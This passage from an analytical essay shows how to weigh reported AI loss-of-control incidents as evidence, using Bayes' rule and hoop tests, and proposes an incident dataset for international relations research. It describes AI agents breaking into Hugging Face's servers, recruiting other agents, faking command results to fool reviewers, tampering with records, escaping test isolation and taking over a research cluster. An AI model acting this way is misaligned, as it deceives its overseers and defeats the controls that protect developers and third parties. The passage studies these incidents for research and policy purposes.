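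### How far does a small failure support a larger claim?

Van Evera's hoop and smoking-gun tests, used earlier for the American chip controls, also apply here. Suppose an author claims that people will suffer a lasting, general loss of control over AI within ten years. If the claim is true, capable agents should already sometimes act against their developers' wishes. They do, so the claim passes this hoop test, though passing proves little. There is no known smoking gun, which would have to be very hard to explain in any other way. One example would be a group of agents that kept running for months on computers its developer couldn't find, while the developer and the government tried to remove it.

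Most evidence falls somewhere between these two kinds, and Bayes' rule shows how far it should change an estimate. The inputs below are invented. Someone starts with a 5 percent probability that the claim is true. They think an incident like the Hugging Face break-in was 80 percent likely to have happened by now if the claim is true, and 40 percent likely if it is false. Their new estimate is:

(0.05 × 0.8) / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.4) = 0.04 / 0.42 ≈ 9.5 percent.

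The incident nearly doubles the estimate, but the claim is still probably false. With the same inputs, a year without such an incident would have lowered the estimate to about 1.7 percent, so anyone who treats the break-in as a warning has to accept that its absence would have been reassuring.

The result depends heavily on how likely the incident was if the claim is false. The table keeps the other two inputs the same.

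| Chance of the incident if the claim is false | New estimate |
|---|---|
| 70% | 5.7% |
| 40% | 9.5% |
| 10% | 30% |
| 1% | 81% |

Skeptics would choose a figure near the top. AI systems have exploited flaws in how they are scored for at least a decade. OpenAI's own example is an old program that learned to circle a boat-racing course, collecting the same targets, instead of finishing the race. If a company gives persistent agents hacking tasks that may be impossible, and weakens the safeguards, a break-in is unsurprising whether or not AI will ever permanently escape control.

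Worried observers would choose a figure nearer the bottom. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* that the events were "exactly what has been predicted". This matters only if the skeptics had predicted something else, and many of them also expected AI to cheat. An alarmed reader on the forum LessWrong admitted that they had expected the general pattern but not details such as agents recruiting others to sacrifice their own runs.

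Ajeya Cotra, another of the investigators, went further, writing in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) that compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". The figure is a judgment of how close the incident came to a takeover, not the probability of one. Cotra based it on the number of agents, their cooperation, their ambition and their attempts to tamper with records. Cotra also made a prediction that researchers can check fairly soon, that agents will probably be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company within six months, or by about the end of February 2027.

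If Cotra is right that agents did not yet have this ability, the way the July incident ended is not very reassuring. Under the possibility principle, it can't count as a case in which agents could have taken lasting control and didn't.

An author could also go wrong by treating related incidents as independent. OpenAI disclosed six more in September. With the invented inputs above, each incident doubles the odds, so seven independent incidents would raise the estimate from 5 percent to about 87 percent. But these seven all happened at one company, with related models and some of the same security weaknesses, so the later ones add much less than the first.

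### Objections to the evidence

Nearly all of this happened during training or testing. The Hugging Face agents were working under reduced safeguards. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks before the incident, and those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the message board. An author therefore can't assume that the AI systems people use at work behave like this. But Hugging Face's servers were real, and its staff had not agreed to take part in a test. The earlier messages in May also came from ordinary training. A company's most capable systems spend a long time in training and testing, so a loss of control could begin before release.

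Another objection is that the incidents are cases of careless engineering. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reported that many security experts thought basic security controls could have prevented many of them. Kai Chen, who leads research on OpenAI's alignment team, told Fried and Sabin that the cause was "a combination" of weak controls and models that had improved faster than the company expected. That seems right, because weak controls can explain why a model's actions succeeded but not why it attempted them. An author should still compare the incidents with what well-protected systems would have allowed before drawing conclusions about AI in general.

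It's also hard to know how representative the published incidents are. A company that looks carefully and reports what it finds will seem more dangerous than one that does neither. Reports rarely say how many runs a company checked, but Beijing Business Today says Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 test runs and found three escapes, or about one in 47,000. All three happened where someone had set up the isolation from the internet wrongly, so the rate among runs with faulty isolation, where an escape was possible, could be far higher. Two outside companies were affected, and neither noticed until Anthropic told them.

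Successful concealment would bias the record in the other direction. In more than 7 percent of the transcripts METR and Redwood examined, an agent faked results by pretending to run one command while running another. The fakes they found were easy to spot, but they could not have counted any they missed.

The last objection is that much of the evidence comes from OpenAI. Three investigators worked at its offices for six days, according to METR's opening statement, which the blog beSpacific (2026) reprinted. The agreement with the company limited them mostly to one week in July. Commenters on LessWrong's copy of the *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* complained that the investigators could not question the main model and had to rely on other OpenAI models to read the transcripts. At least one of those other models seems to have played down what an agent had done. The newsletter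 Platformer pointed out that the investigation left out the agents' later takeover of an OpenAI research cluster, about which the company has published little.

METR took no payment, and it stated that, apart from the removals marked in the report, OpenAI had removed nothing important to its conclusions. Much of what OpenAI disclosed was also embarrassing, and historians usually trust a source more when it admits something against its own interest. This helps with the main facts, since Hugging Face had already reported the intrusion itself, but it helps less with what OpenAI left out. An author should treat the published account like a government's official history of its own mistake, which is useful but shaped by people who decided how much to disclose.

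### From incident reports to a dataset

In September, OpenAI voluntarily promised to publish simple cases within six business days and cases needing a minor investigation within twelve. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and let outsiders investigate or review the worst ones.

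California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most capable models to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. Starting January 1, 2027, New York's RAISE Act will give large developers 72 hours. A few years of such reports could give IR scholars a list of AI incidents similar to the list of cyber incidents between rival states.

But SB 53 defines these incidents narrowly. It covers loss of control only if someone is hurt or killed. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Nobody was hurt at Hugging Face, and Greenblatt found that the agents rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people, so a lawyer could argue that the most important incident so far did not have to be reported.

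Coverage of unreleased models also matters, because the model mainly responsible for the July break-in was never meant for release. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company follows California's law, applies to internal models only in some cases, for risks that come from getting around oversight.

Even complete reports might not reach researchers. SB 53 exempts the reports from California's public records law, and yearly summaries will combine and anonymize them starting in 2027. A scholar could use the summaries to count incidents but not to trace how any one of them happened. Existing public databases rely on voluntary reports and usually lack agents' written reasoning. The investigators learned from such reasoning why the agents had joined the attack.

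A dataset that IR scholars could use would need to record at least the following:

| What to record | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| How many runs could have produced an escape | Without this, nobody can calculate a rate |
| Attempts that safeguards stopped | A list of only the worst failures would repeat the mistake Geddes described |
| When it began, when someone noticed, and what ended it | This separates brief losses from lasting ones, and working safeguards from luck |
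| What the agents did after people tried to stop them | This is the closest evidence on whether control could be lost for good |
| The countries of the developer and the victim | Scholars of conflict usually compare pairs of states |
| Whom the victim first blamed, and which governments spoke to each other | An AI accident could look like an attack |

The last row matters most for the hypothetical manuscript about attacking a rival close to AGI. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in four days before OpenAI connected it to its own agents. If the servers had belonged to a Chinese ministry, officials in Beijing would have had to decide during those days whether the United States was attacking them. The July incident doesn't show what they would have decided, but a record of several such cross-border incidents might.

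Researchers would also have to agree on what counts as one incident. The same events of July could be one incident, or three if they count the attacks on Hugging Face, on another company's platform and on OpenAI's own systems separately.

Reports required by American states will also contain little about Chinese companies. Until China publishes comparable records, or the two governments act on their agreement to share information, a dataset might show far more incidents in the United States only because American companies have to report them.
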